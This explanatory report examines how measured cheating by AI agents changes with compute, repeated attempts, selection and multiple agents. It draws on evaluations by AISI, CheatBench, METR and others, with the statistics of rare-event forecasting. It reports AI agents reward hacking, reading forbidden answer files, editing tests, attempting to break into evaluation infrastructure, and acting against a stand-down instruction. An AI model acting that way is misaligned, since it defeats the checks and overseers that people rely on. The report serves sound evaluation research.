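# How cheating and other misbehaviour by AI agents changes with compute, number of attempts and number of agents

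## What is counted and what is scaled

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in such a feedback loop. An attempt is one run of an agent at a task from a fresh start. A checker then passes or fails the attempt, or gives it a score. The checker may be a program, such as a set of software tests, or a second model that reads the work.

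Agents sometimes satisfy the checker, or try to, in a way that the task forbids or its designers did not intend. For example, they search the web for a published answer, open the file that holds the expected output, or tamper with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking, reward gaming or cheating. It is hard to say whether it becomes more frequent when developers put more computing power ("compute") into a task, because "more frequent" can refer to at least four rates and "more compute" to at least five procedures.

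*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* was published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope, or against its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. An agent can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive. Misbehaviour is any unwanted action by an agent, and cheating is the kind that researchers measure most often.

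In AISI's tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI accidentally misconfigured one task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an external service on the open internet, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have worked against less secure infrastructure. Attempts like this count as cheating even when they fail, which affects the totals.

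### Four rates from one set of runs

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of three tasks, with the following invented results. A language model's compute is usually measured in tokens, the chunks of text that the model reads and writes.

| Task | Attempts | Tokens | Passed honestly | Passed by cheating | Cheated and failed | Failed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 200,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
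| B | 4 | 200,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 600,000 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 12 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The per-attempt rate, written q, is the chance that a single attempt contains cheating, successful or not. Four of the twelve attempts do, so q is 33%.

The any-attempt rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task contains cheating. With k = 4, the rate is 67%, because tasks B and C each have at least one attempt with cheating. If only two of the four attempts at each task were picked at random, the expected rate would be 50%. The 33%, 50% and 67% figures all describe the same agent with the same behaviour.

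The cheated share of passes is the fraction of passing attempts that passed by cheating, so it leaves out failed attempts. Three of the six passes came from cheating, so the share is 50%. For a single task it equals c/(p + c), where p is the honest success rate (the chance that one attempt passes without cheating) and c is the cheated pass rate (the chance that one attempt passes by cheating). On task B, p and c are both one quarter, so the share is 50%. On task C, p is zero, so the share is 100%, although one of the four attempts involved no cheating. The share can rise even if the agent cheats as often as before, because honest passes can become rarer.

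The last measure is the rate per token, which here is four cheating attempts per million tokens. Tasks B and C both have a rate of five per million, but the per-attempt rate is three times as high on C because attempts at C are three times as long. A rate per step, meaning per action the agent takes, behaves the same way.

Published cheating rates use different denominators. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several rates from 2026. An audit by the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its *successful solutions* on one coding benchmark. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of *attempts* on an early version of another. Transluce, a research group, judged that nearly 2% of real coding *transcripts* showed flagrant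 or highly consequential cheating. These three rates can't be meaningfully ranked against each other because each is a percentage of something different.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides two of the rates for the same runs. The study tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges from the public benchmark Cybench under three different prompts, and audited each of the 1,518 runs for cheating. Under the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average honest pass rate was 26.1%. The difference, 15.4% of attempts, is the cheated pass rate. Dividing it by the 41.5% pass rate gives the headline figure that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The paper also reports a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%. If that is the share of all attempts that involved cheating, as the name suggests, then slightly under half of the cheating attempts passed.

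Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with an earlier audit by the US standards institute NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Because the 0.3% is a share of all logs, it is better compared with 33.0% or 15.4%, which are both still far higher.

### Ways to spend more compute

A compute budget is the tokens, steps or money that an agent or group of agents may spend on a task. It can grow in several ways, and there is reason to expect each to affect cheating differently.

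- Repeated attempts: the agent starts afresh k times. The any-attempt rate climbs even if every attempt is exactly as likely to involve cheating as the first.
- Selection: a developer makes many attempts and keeps one, either because it passes or because the checker rates it highest (best-of-k). The agent behaves no differently, but a checker that cannot tell a good cheat from a good solution may fill the surviving set with cheats.
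- Longer reasoning: the model writes more text before it acts. The extra thought could turn up an honest solution, a loophole, or the rule that forbids the loophole, so the direction is not obvious in advance.
- Longer runs: the agent takes more steps within one attempt, which adds occasions to cheat and also adds honest failures that may push it towards a shortcut.
- More agents: several agents work at once. If they can communicate, a shortcut that one of them finds is open to all. OpenAI sells a version of this. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that an "ultra mode", which hands parts of the work to subagents, raised that model's score on a command-line benchmark from 88.8 to 91.9.

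Repetition and selection leave q alone and change only what an observer sees or keeps. The other three can change q itself.

Compute is also distinct from task difficulty and task size. Task difficulty is how low the honest success rate is at a stated compute budget, and task size is the number of steps or parts in a task, however hard each one is. Agents tend to use more compute on difficult tasks and may also cheat more on them, so it is easy to mistake an effect of difficulty for an effect of compute.

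### What current measurements find

AISI ran five models through its cyber tests without prompting any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the per-attempt rates from AISI's chart: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) also reports 475 runs for each model. If the runs were independent, the 95% margins would be about ±3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and ±2.5 for Mythos Preview, so those two models probably do differ, but models with adjacent rates may not. Repeated runs of the same task would widen the margins.

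AISI counted cheating with a language-model monitor, which read the full sequence of reasoning and actions in each run and flagged the run if it contained any cheating. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. It found no trend with capability across the five models, and it attributes the differences between them largely to how developers trained them.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, produces far higher numbers. It has ten categories of task, including mathematical research, creative writing, protein design, board games and software repair. Most contain a planted clue that leads to a shortcut. In one, the agent must work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the reference coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the pointer, but trying to read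 or use the file counts as cheating. In a protein-design run, Claude Opus 5 went looking for a colleague's files after seven of its designs were rejected. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, then opened one with its next command.

In the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest overall rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, at 77.9%. GPT-6 Astra is in between, at about 47%. The first published values were higher, ranging from 48.2% (Astra) to 81.5% (Grok 4.6) in Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), from 22 September. Astra's rate barely changed. The lowest rate fell mainly because the list of models changed, and Opus 5.5 is now far below the rest. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* later reported the paper's values, rounded.

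CheatBench's cheating rates are several times higher than AISI's, but the two can't be compared directly, because no model appears in both AISI's five and CheatBench's main table of nine, and the tests measure different things. AISI counts shortcuts that models happened to find in tasks with stated rules. CheatBench plants the shortcut and mostly relies on common sense to convey that honest work is expected, since a list of prohibitions would make it a test of following instructions. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%. Some CheatBench tasks also can't be passed honestly. For example, the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number.

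CheatBench's overall figure averages ten category scores that use different units. Eight are per-attempt rates. Software repair uses an any-attempt rate, which counts a task as positive if any recorded attempt at it cheats. The sycophancy score measures how far a model's probability estimates drift towards what the user hopes or believes, so it isn't a rate. Scores also depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3's average over the nine categories other than sycophancy was 41.6% with the developer's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one.

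A third test, from the security company Gray Swan, gives different results from CheatBench for some of the same models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which score 11%, 78% and 75% on CheatBench. The lowest value is 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. If that means 125 runs per model, 0.8% is a single run. The same result would be one in 25, or 4%, if it were counted by scenario.

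### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators treat cheating can also make a measurement of something else unreliable. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

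METR usually scores such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Scoring them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

In the invented runs above, for example, the agent attempts task C, the longest of the three, four times. It succeeds in none of those attempts under the first rule and in three under the second. The third rule leaves only one attempt, which failed. If that attempt had also involved cheating, task C would have dropped out of the data. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way.

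Each rule also has its own fault. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the agent could not have done the work honestly, though nobody observed whether it could. Scoring it as success credits the agent with work it did not do. If attempts with cheating are discarded, they are unlikely to be a random sample if agents cheat more where honest work is going badly.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and notes that the harness prompts and the exact task wording may affect how much cheating it sees. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

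## Many independent attempts at the same task

For a single task, the any-attempt rate can be calculated from the per-attempt rate q. Each attempt is clean (free of cheating) with probability 1 − q. Attempts that start afresh and share nothing are independent, so all k of them are clean with probability (1 − q)^k. The any-attempt rate is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each attempt independently has a q = 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one attempt cheats is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. A hundred attempts contain one cheating attempt on average, but the chance is below 100% because some batches of a hundred contain several and others contain none.

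So an any-attempt rate that rises with k is not evidence that extra compute changes how an agent behaves. The rise may still matter to the operator. If a single attempt could do damage, as in the attempted break-in at AISI, the operator's risk is the chance that any attempt in the batch does damage. If the harm comes from relying on a cheated result, the risk also depends on which attempt the operator keeps.

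The formula also assumes that one attempt can't influence another. It fails if an agent leaves files that a later attempt can read, or if agents communicate. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes a scenario in which a forecast based on a single agent was very inaccurate for a group of interacting agents.

### When the rate differs between tasks

Putting a published average into the formula gives the right any-attempt rate only if q is the same on every task, and some tasks have much easier shortcuts than others. For example, AISI's per-attempt rate for Claude Mythos Preview was 7.8%, which would give an any-attempt rate of 56% over ten attempts if q were 7.8% on every task.

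Suppose q is 10% on one task in ten and zero on the rest, so the average is still 1%. After 100 attempts at each task, almost every task where q is 10% has had at least one cheating attempt, and the others have had none. The any-attempt rate across tasks is about 10%, compared with 63% when q is 1% on every task, and more attempts can't raise it above 10%.

For a given average q, variation in q between tasks lowers the average any-attempt rate whenever k is two or more, because each further increase in q raises the rate by less. At k = 100, two tasks that both have a q of 1% each have an any-attempt rate of 63%. If q is instead 2% on one task and zero on the other, the rates are 87% and zero, which average about 43%. Applying the formula to the average q therefore gives an upper limit on the average any-attempt rate.

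In practice q probably takes many values. A convenient way to describe them is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is small, many tasks have a q very close to zero. Averaging (1 − q)^k over this distribution gives the fraction of tasks with no cheating in k attempts:

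Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For large k, the ratio Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k) approaches k^(−a), so the clean fraction falls roughly as a constant times k^(−a), a power law. For example, with a = 1 and b = 99, the exact expression simplifies to 99/(99 + k), which is close to 99/k when k is large.

The exponent is a because of the tasks with very small q. After k attempts, nearly all tasks with q well above 1/k have had at least one case of cheating, so the tasks with none are mostly those with q below about 1/k. Near zero, the density of q is roughly proportional to q^(a−1), so the share of tasks with q below 1/k is roughly proportional to (1/k)^a.

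The table gives any-attempt rates for four invented sets of tasks, each with an average q of 1%.

| How q varies across tasks | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% on one task in ten, zero elsewhere | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |

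An evaluator who made one attempt per task could not tell these four sets apart. The differences are still modest at ten attempts but very large at a thousand.

Variation between tasks can also look like a change in behaviour. In the last row, suppose an evaluator drops every task on which the agent has cheated and keeps testing the rest. After k clean attempts per task, the chance of cheating on the next attempt is a/(a + b + k), which falls from 1% at k = 0 to 0.09% at k = 100. The chance falls because the tasks with high q were removed, not because the agent became more honest.

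### Where the power law comes from

The evidence for this pattern comes from attempts to solve problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured "coverage", the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For most tasks and models, the negative logarithm of coverage fell as a power of k. This power law fitted some curves poorly, including one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematics.

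This was puzzling because, for any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail should shrink exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues resolved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), using Brown's data for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The chance of failure did shrink exponentially on each problem, but the average across problems followed a power law because a few had extremely low success rates and stayed unsolved after many attempts.

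They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates behaves like a power with exponent a − 1 near zero. The Beta distribution meets this condition, as does a uniform distribution starting at zero, which gives an exponent of 1. They state the result for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the unsolved fraction when nearly every problem has been solved. Repeated attack prompts mostly gave the same pattern, except on one model that every prompt could break within the budget, where the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

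The same mathematics applies to cheating if we replace "solves the problem" with "cheats", but the distribution might have a different shape. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help to produce the power law by choosing problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern. Designers of ordinary benchmarks don't choose tasks to vary in how tempting it is to cheat on them. Some tasks may offer no shortcut, so their q is exactly zero. If these make up a third of the set, the fraction of tasks on which the agent never cheats levels off at one third, however many attempts it makes.

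The low end of the distribution matters most and is the hardest to measure. With 100 attempts per task, a q of 0.1% and a q of 0.001% both usually produce no cheating. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution in which the share of problems with success rates below 1/n, where n is the number of samples per problem, matches the share with no observed successes. In tests on synthetic data, this recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averages. However, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the fit consistently underestimates success rates, because it sorts them into bins that are wider at small values. Underestimating cheating rates in this way would make a large deployment look safer than it is.

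### Estimating the rate from a limited number of attempts

For k no larger than the number of attempts already made, no assumption about the distribution is necessary. If an agent made n attempts at a task and m of them involved cheating, an unbiased estimate of the any-attempt rate is

1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Schaeffer and colleagues credit the estimator, in its original use for success rates, to Chen and colleagues (2021). It considers every possible group of k attempts and counts the share that contain at least one cheating attempt. Each group is itself a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the average over groups is correct in expectation.

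Suppose an agent cheats in 2 of 20 attempts and the evaluator wants the chance of at least one cheating attempt in five (k = 5). Of the 15,504 possible groups of five attempts, 8,568 contain no cheating, so the estimate is 44.7%. Putting the observed 10% into the any-attempt formula gives 41.0%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because of the same diminishing returns in q.

With several tasks, the evaluator should calculate the estimate for each task and then average them. The 50% for two attempts in the three-task example is the average of 0%, 50% and 100%. Pooling the twelve attempts, four of which involved cheating, would give 58%, because pooling treats the tasks as if they all had the same q.

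The estimator can't go beyond k = n, since 20 attempts contain no group of 50. No other estimate based on n attempts can be unbiased for every q when k exceeds n, because its expected value is a polynomial in q of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − q)^k has degree k. In practice, extrapolating to larger k is hardest when an evaluator sees no cheating. Zero cases in 100 attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with any q up to about 3%, so the any-attempt rate over 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from zero to almost 100%.

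### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

Going further requires an assumption about what the evaluator hasn't seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume that the most dangerous inputs follow a regular pattern. They consider a deployment with many queries, each with its own "elicitation probability" q, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one bad response is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ), which is the any-attempt formula with a different q for each query.

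The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same distribution as the deployment.
2. Estimate q for each query. If the behaviour is one specific output, the model's own token probabilities give q directly. Otherwise the evaluator has to sample many responses.
3. Convert each q to a score, −log(−log q), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. The highest of 1,000 scores is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds.
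5. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the rarity of interest, such as one query in 100,000.
6. Convert the score on the line back to a probability.

In an invented example, the line puts q at 0.01% for the riskiest query in 100 and at 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000, so −log q falls by a quarter between the two points. Because the line is straight, −log q falls by a quarter of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000. The straight line is justified by extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction above a score becomes nearly linear in the score at the top end.

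In their main test, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to produce specific instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted one bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

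A second test covered power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The model was answering multiple-choice questions under different system prompts rather than acting as an agent, and Jones and colleagues warn that its answers might not reflect what it would do in more open-ended settings. They tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and always drew both from the same distribution.

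*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives three reasons the forecast can be wrong even then. First, ten points determine the whole line, so some of the error is chance, and with the usual plotting method this tends to make the forecast too high. Second, the tail may not be straight, which can push the forecast either way. Third, a rare kind of input may be missing from the evaluation but present in the deployment, which makes the forecast too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of a response opening with an offensive word for all eleven language models tested.

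For cheating, the most serious problem seems to be that a sample can miss a whole kind of input. A task with an accidentally exposed answer file may be one in ten thousand, and scores on a thousand ordinary tasks give little information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster could solve this from the common inputs alone, so they fine-tune the model until its worst cases match the forecast. One of their tests uses an agent, though it is much simpler than a language model with a command line: a small neural network that crosses a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps, so a sample of 96 usually had none, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. Their fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Correcting the forecasts afterwards raised these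 factors to 52 and 26 respectively.

Other work from 2026 estimates the probability of a rare event directly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that the event happens more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each sample by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. They were motivated by agents, but tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Long agent runs would be harder, because the weight of a sample is a product over all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differed by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight would differ from 1 by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.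 Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the budget towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the event.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts Jones's forecasting method, which helps to anticipate when failures will appear at scale, with direct estimation, which measures how likely one particular event is. An evaluator with a fixed budget must also choose which of the apparently clean inputs to try again. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks these inputs using the first few results and features that prompts share, without estimating q for each.

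Cost is likely to be a large obstacle to applying any of this to agents. When Jones and colleagues measured q by repeated sampling, they drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. By comparison, AISI's figures are based on 475 agent runs per model.

### Attempts by an auditor

Some evaluations give more attempts to an auditor instead of having the agent repeat a fixed task. The auditor is a second model that looks for scenarios in which the agent misbehaves. It can change the scenario after each failed attempt, so its success rate depends on both how well it searches and how readily the agent misbehaves.

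*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use an auditor's compute. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which the auditor invents a scenario and writes the results of the agent's tool calls. Their standard audit was a single conversation of up to 30 auditor turns. In the extra-attempts version, the auditor had 235 turns and could go back and try another branch. It produced a median of five to nine branches per audit, depending on the model, and the researchers kept the one that judge models rated most concerning on a scale from 0 to 1.

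The selected branches were more concerning than the standard audits for all three models. Counting only branches that followed the original audit instruction about as well as the first branch did, the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.13 to 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for GPT-5.5.

These scores measure severity, so they can't go into the any-attempt formula. The branches also weren't repeats of one task. Scores for following the instruction fell from 0.85–0.88 on the first branch to around 0.43–0.52 from the fourth onwards, partly because the auditor began to vary its approach. The first branches alone were typically 3.5 to 6 times as long as a standard audit, so the comparison changes both the number of attempts and their length. Picking the highest score also tends to select branches that the judges scored too high. When Ahlqvist and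 colleagues picked Sonnet 4.6's most realistic branch, its realism score was 26% on the comparisons used to pick it and 18% on fresh ones.

The alternative was to spend a similar amount on making the audit more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. At every turn, the auditor drafted four candidate actions and revised each one twice using feedback from a copy of the agent's model. Another copy then chose the candidate that looked most like real use. This process selects among actions within a single audit, so it doesn't show the worst result from four separate audits. The copies judged the resulting audits of Sonnet 4.6 more realistic than a real transcript in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. Most of the improvement came from the revisions, since drafting more candidates without revising them barely helped.

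In more realistic audits, the concerning score rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In one standard audit, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station, found evidence of falsified reports and alerted the regulator. It sent a second alert after a director had told it to stand down. In the realistic version, no permit limit was exceeded, the plant manager was reachable and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised a single alert through the authorised channel and left the decision about the reports to management.

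## Keeping an attempt that passes a check

An operator who has an agent attempt a task repeatedly usually wants one answer, and often stops at the first attempt that passes the checker. The chance that this attempt cheated differs from the any-attempt rate, which also counts cheating in the discarded failed attempts.

Each attempt has three possible outcomes: an honest pass with probability p, a cheated pass with probability c, or a failure with probability 1 − p − c. The operator makes up to k attempts and keeps the first pass. The first attempt is a cheated pass with probability c. The second attempt happens only if the first one failed, so it adds (1 − p − c) × c, the third adds (1 − p − c)² × c, and so on. Summing the series over k attempts gives the chance of ending with a cheat:

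c/(p + c) × [1 − (1 − p − c)^k]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the k attempts passes. The fraction in front of it is the share of passes that are cheats, which does not depend on k. So for a single task, more attempts make the operator more likely to get an answer but do not change the chance that the answer is a cheat. If c is 2% and p is 20%, that chance is 2/22, or 9%. If c is still 2% but p is only 0.5%, it is 2/2.5, or 80%.

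*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), which covers imperfect checkers in general, proves the same formula for correct and incorrect answers. It also shows that keeping the first accepted answer is equivalent to making all k attempts and picking an accepted one at random, so stopping early saves compute without making the kept answer any worse. In simulations on competition programming problems, stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget for about the same success rate.

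In the formula, an attempt that cheats and fails counts as a failure, so c can be much smaller than the per-attempt rate q. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that all 14 models in one set of logs had tried to guess a Cybench flag without solving the challenge, and that no guess had succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, some models edited the tests, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. The only cases here that count towards c are the 5 of the 498 tasks that o4-mini passed by removing existing checks or adding code that catered to the tests.

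### Why the share rises across a set of tasks

The cheated share can depend on k when an operator works on many tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 20%, and half are hard, with p = 0.5%. Both kinds have c = 2%.

| Attempts allowed | Easy tasks with an answer | Hard tasks with an answer | All tasks with a cheated answer | Cheated share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 2.5% | 2% | 16% |
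| 10 | 92% | 22% | 13% | 23% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | 41% | 43% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 45% | 45% |

The share of cheats rises with more attempts because more of the kept answers come from hard tasks. The agent behaves the same way throughout, and is no more likely to pass by cheating on a hard task than on an easy one. With one attempt, 90% of the kept answers come from easy tasks. After ten attempts, nearly all the easy tasks have an answer, so most new answers come from hard tasks, where four in five passes are cheats. Of the answers gained by going from 10 attempts to 100, 72% are cheats.

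In general, the overall share is an average of the tasks' cheated shares, weighted by each task's chance of getting an answer. With one attempt, the weights are proportional to p + c. With unlimited attempts, every task the agent can pass at all has the same weight, so the overall share ends up higher than it started if tasks with low pass rates tend to have high cheated shares.

The cheated share can also fall as attempts increase. Suppose half the tasks have an exposed answer key, which the agent uses successfully in 50% of attempts, and the agent never passes these tasks any other way. The other half have no shortcut, and the agent solves them honestly in 5% of attempts. The cheated share is then 91% with one attempt per task and 50% with unlimited attempts, because the agent usually needs fewer attempts to cheat than to solve a task honestly.

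### Resampling until the tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, was the first full treatment of repeated attempts with an imperfect checker. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. Each problem's original tests served as the checker, and a program that passed them but failed a much larger set of extra tests counted as a false positive. The study had at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model.

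Weaker models had a larger share of false positives among their passing programs. This share limits the accuracy that resampling can reach. If, on every problem, 20% of a model's passing programs are wrong, its accuracy can't exceed 80% even with unlimited attempts. For several weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not have matched it with any number of attempts.

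Stroebl and colleagues also found that false positives became more common in later attempts, even though each attempt starts afresh. They explain that most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, and the model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. Their theoretical model uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. 87% of programs are correct on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. Under the formula above, these values imply that 16% of kept answers are wrong with one attempt and 28% with unlimited attempts.

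They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a correct answer earns 1 point, a false positive loses a fixed number of points, and there is no penalty for using compute. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they highlight. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

If a false positive subtracts L points, one more attempt at a task gains p − L × c on average. This has the same sign for every attempt, so the best number of attempts at a single task is either zero or unlimited. A finite limit makes sense when the operator can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. In the two-task example with L = 4, an attempt gains 0.12 points on an easy task and loses 0.075 on a hard one. The tasks still unanswered are increasingly the hard ones, so the average gain turns negative after three attempts. With L = 1 it turns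 negative after twelve, and with L = 10 even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

These limits varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the false-positive rate rose slowly and the best number of attempts was often much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not identify a reason.

A more capable model's errors can be harder to catch even though the programs it gets past the tests are more likely to be correct. Iyengar reports that on HumanEval, the share of *wrong programs* that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' comparison between models, which concerns the share of *passing programs* that were wrong, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If we assume accuracies of 10% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one, wrong programs make up 12% of the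 weak model's passes and 3% of the strong model's.

### Spending compute on the checker

An operator can also use more compute to check each answer more carefully. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote over nine such verdicts. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The judges' errors overlapped, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, where the errors overlapped less, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question. A convincing cheat would presumably pass repeated checks, as many of the wrong mathematics answers did.

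A stricter checker usually lowers both p and c, so it is most useful when there are attempts to spare. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, using 22 attempts by a coding agent at each of 492 bugs. A judge model estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt, rejecting every fix rated below 50% reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected fixes were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them. The paper's planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The experiment measured whether the kept fixes were correct and did not count cheating.

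### Mistakes and cheats

Most false positives in these experiments were probably ordinary mistakes. When Stroebl and colleagues inspected ten of them, they found errors such as converting decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they used only whole numbers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives, in which the agent exploits something like a leaked solution. Other false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests.

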